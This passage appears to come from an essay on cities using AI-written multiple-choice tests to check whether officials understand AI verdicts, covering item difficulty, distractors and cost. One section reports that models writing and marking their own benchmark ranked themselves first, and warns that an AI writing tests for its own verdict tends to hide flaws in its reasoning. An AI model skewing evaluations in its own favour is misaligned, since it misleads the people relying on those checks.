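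How people use the AI may matter as much as which AI they use. *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (Tian, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared items that GPT-5 wrote in a single step with items from a longer process using the same model. In the longer process, one part of the system planned the questions, others wrote them, and another checked them against a list of criteria. The longer process produced items that were harder and better at separating strong readers from weak ones.

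#### Wrong answers are the hard part

A model that can answer a question correctly may still fail to predict which wrong answer people will find tempting. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), the best model picked students' most common wrong answer out of three options 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The simulated students in *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) predicted the difficulty of mathematics questions well, but didn't reliably predict which wrong answer real students would choose. Models that were worse at mathematics mostly made better simulated students, presumably because they had difficulty with the questions themselves.

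Stronger models may not solve this problem. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of items in a reading and writing test. Asking several models for distractors may not help much either, since *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that different models' suggestions resemble one another and differ from those people write.

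The medical exams had between 73 and 304 test takers, enough for researchers to find at least the worst items afterwards. A city with eight officials can't do that. If it unknowingly uses items that 60 per cent of reciters and 75 per cent of people who understand answer correctly, four right answers and one wrong give odds of 1.5 to 1 that an official understands, instead of 8 to 1. The city should at least try AI-written items on a few dozen people first, including some who clearly understand the subject. If those people disagree with the answer key, the key may be wrong.

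#### When the AI writes the test for its own verdict

The AI that produced the verdict is a bad choice to write the test. It might repeat its mistakes in the answer key, and it will tend to write cases that fit its reason for the verdict and miss any that would expose a flaw in that reason.

The nearest evidence comes from AIs that test other AIs. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), models wrote texts for a translation test and also marked the translations. Each model ranked itself first, contrary to the consensus of the others, and the bias came from both the writing and the marking. The study compared rival translation systems rather than testing officials, so it shows only that whoever writes a test can affect who does well in it.

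AIs don't always favour their own output, though. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured how 20 models judged their own output against equally good output from others. Eight preferred their own, nine preferred the others' and three were close to neutral. A city can't simply lower the scores to correct for bias, because it doesn't know whether its AI favours its own output or that of others.

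Having a different model rewrite the items might remove some of the first model's habits, but *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* warns that it could introduce the second model's. A human expert is safer but more expensive. The city can limit the expense by letting the AI draft the near cases and paying a person to decide all the right answers and write the contrast cases, which are the most likely to expose a faulty reason.

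### When a test isn't worth its cost

A rough calculation shows how costly mistakes must be for the test to be worth its cost. Suppose a five-item test costs $3,000 to write, try out and supervise, and half the officials who do this job don't understand verdicts of this kind. Suppose also that an official who doesn't understand has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a bad verdict she would otherwise have caught, and that the test fails 95 per cent of such officials. If everyone who fails then gets help that works, the test prevents a mistake in about 2.4 per cent of decisions (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95). It pays for itself only if the average mistake would cost more than about $125,000.

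That leaves out the time lost by the 16 per cent of people who understand but fail. But a test that covers ten similar decisions can pay for itself when the stakes of each are about a tenth as high. Extending cancer screening to a whole city could easily justify $3,000, unlike choosing which leaflet to print.

Trattner similarly argues that what people can do without an AI matters most when they use the AI repeatedly, there is a strategy to learn, they are likely to face similar situations without equivalent help, and mistakes have real consequences. In other cases, "A calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic." A city that will see only one survival figure in ten years would do better to pay an epidemiologist to read the verdict than to run the test. The test is also not worth running for a claim that a clerk can check completely in an hour.

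The result must also be able to change what happens next. If the council will let the official sign regardless of her score, or if nobody is available to help her when she fails, the city would do better to spend the money on checking the verdict.
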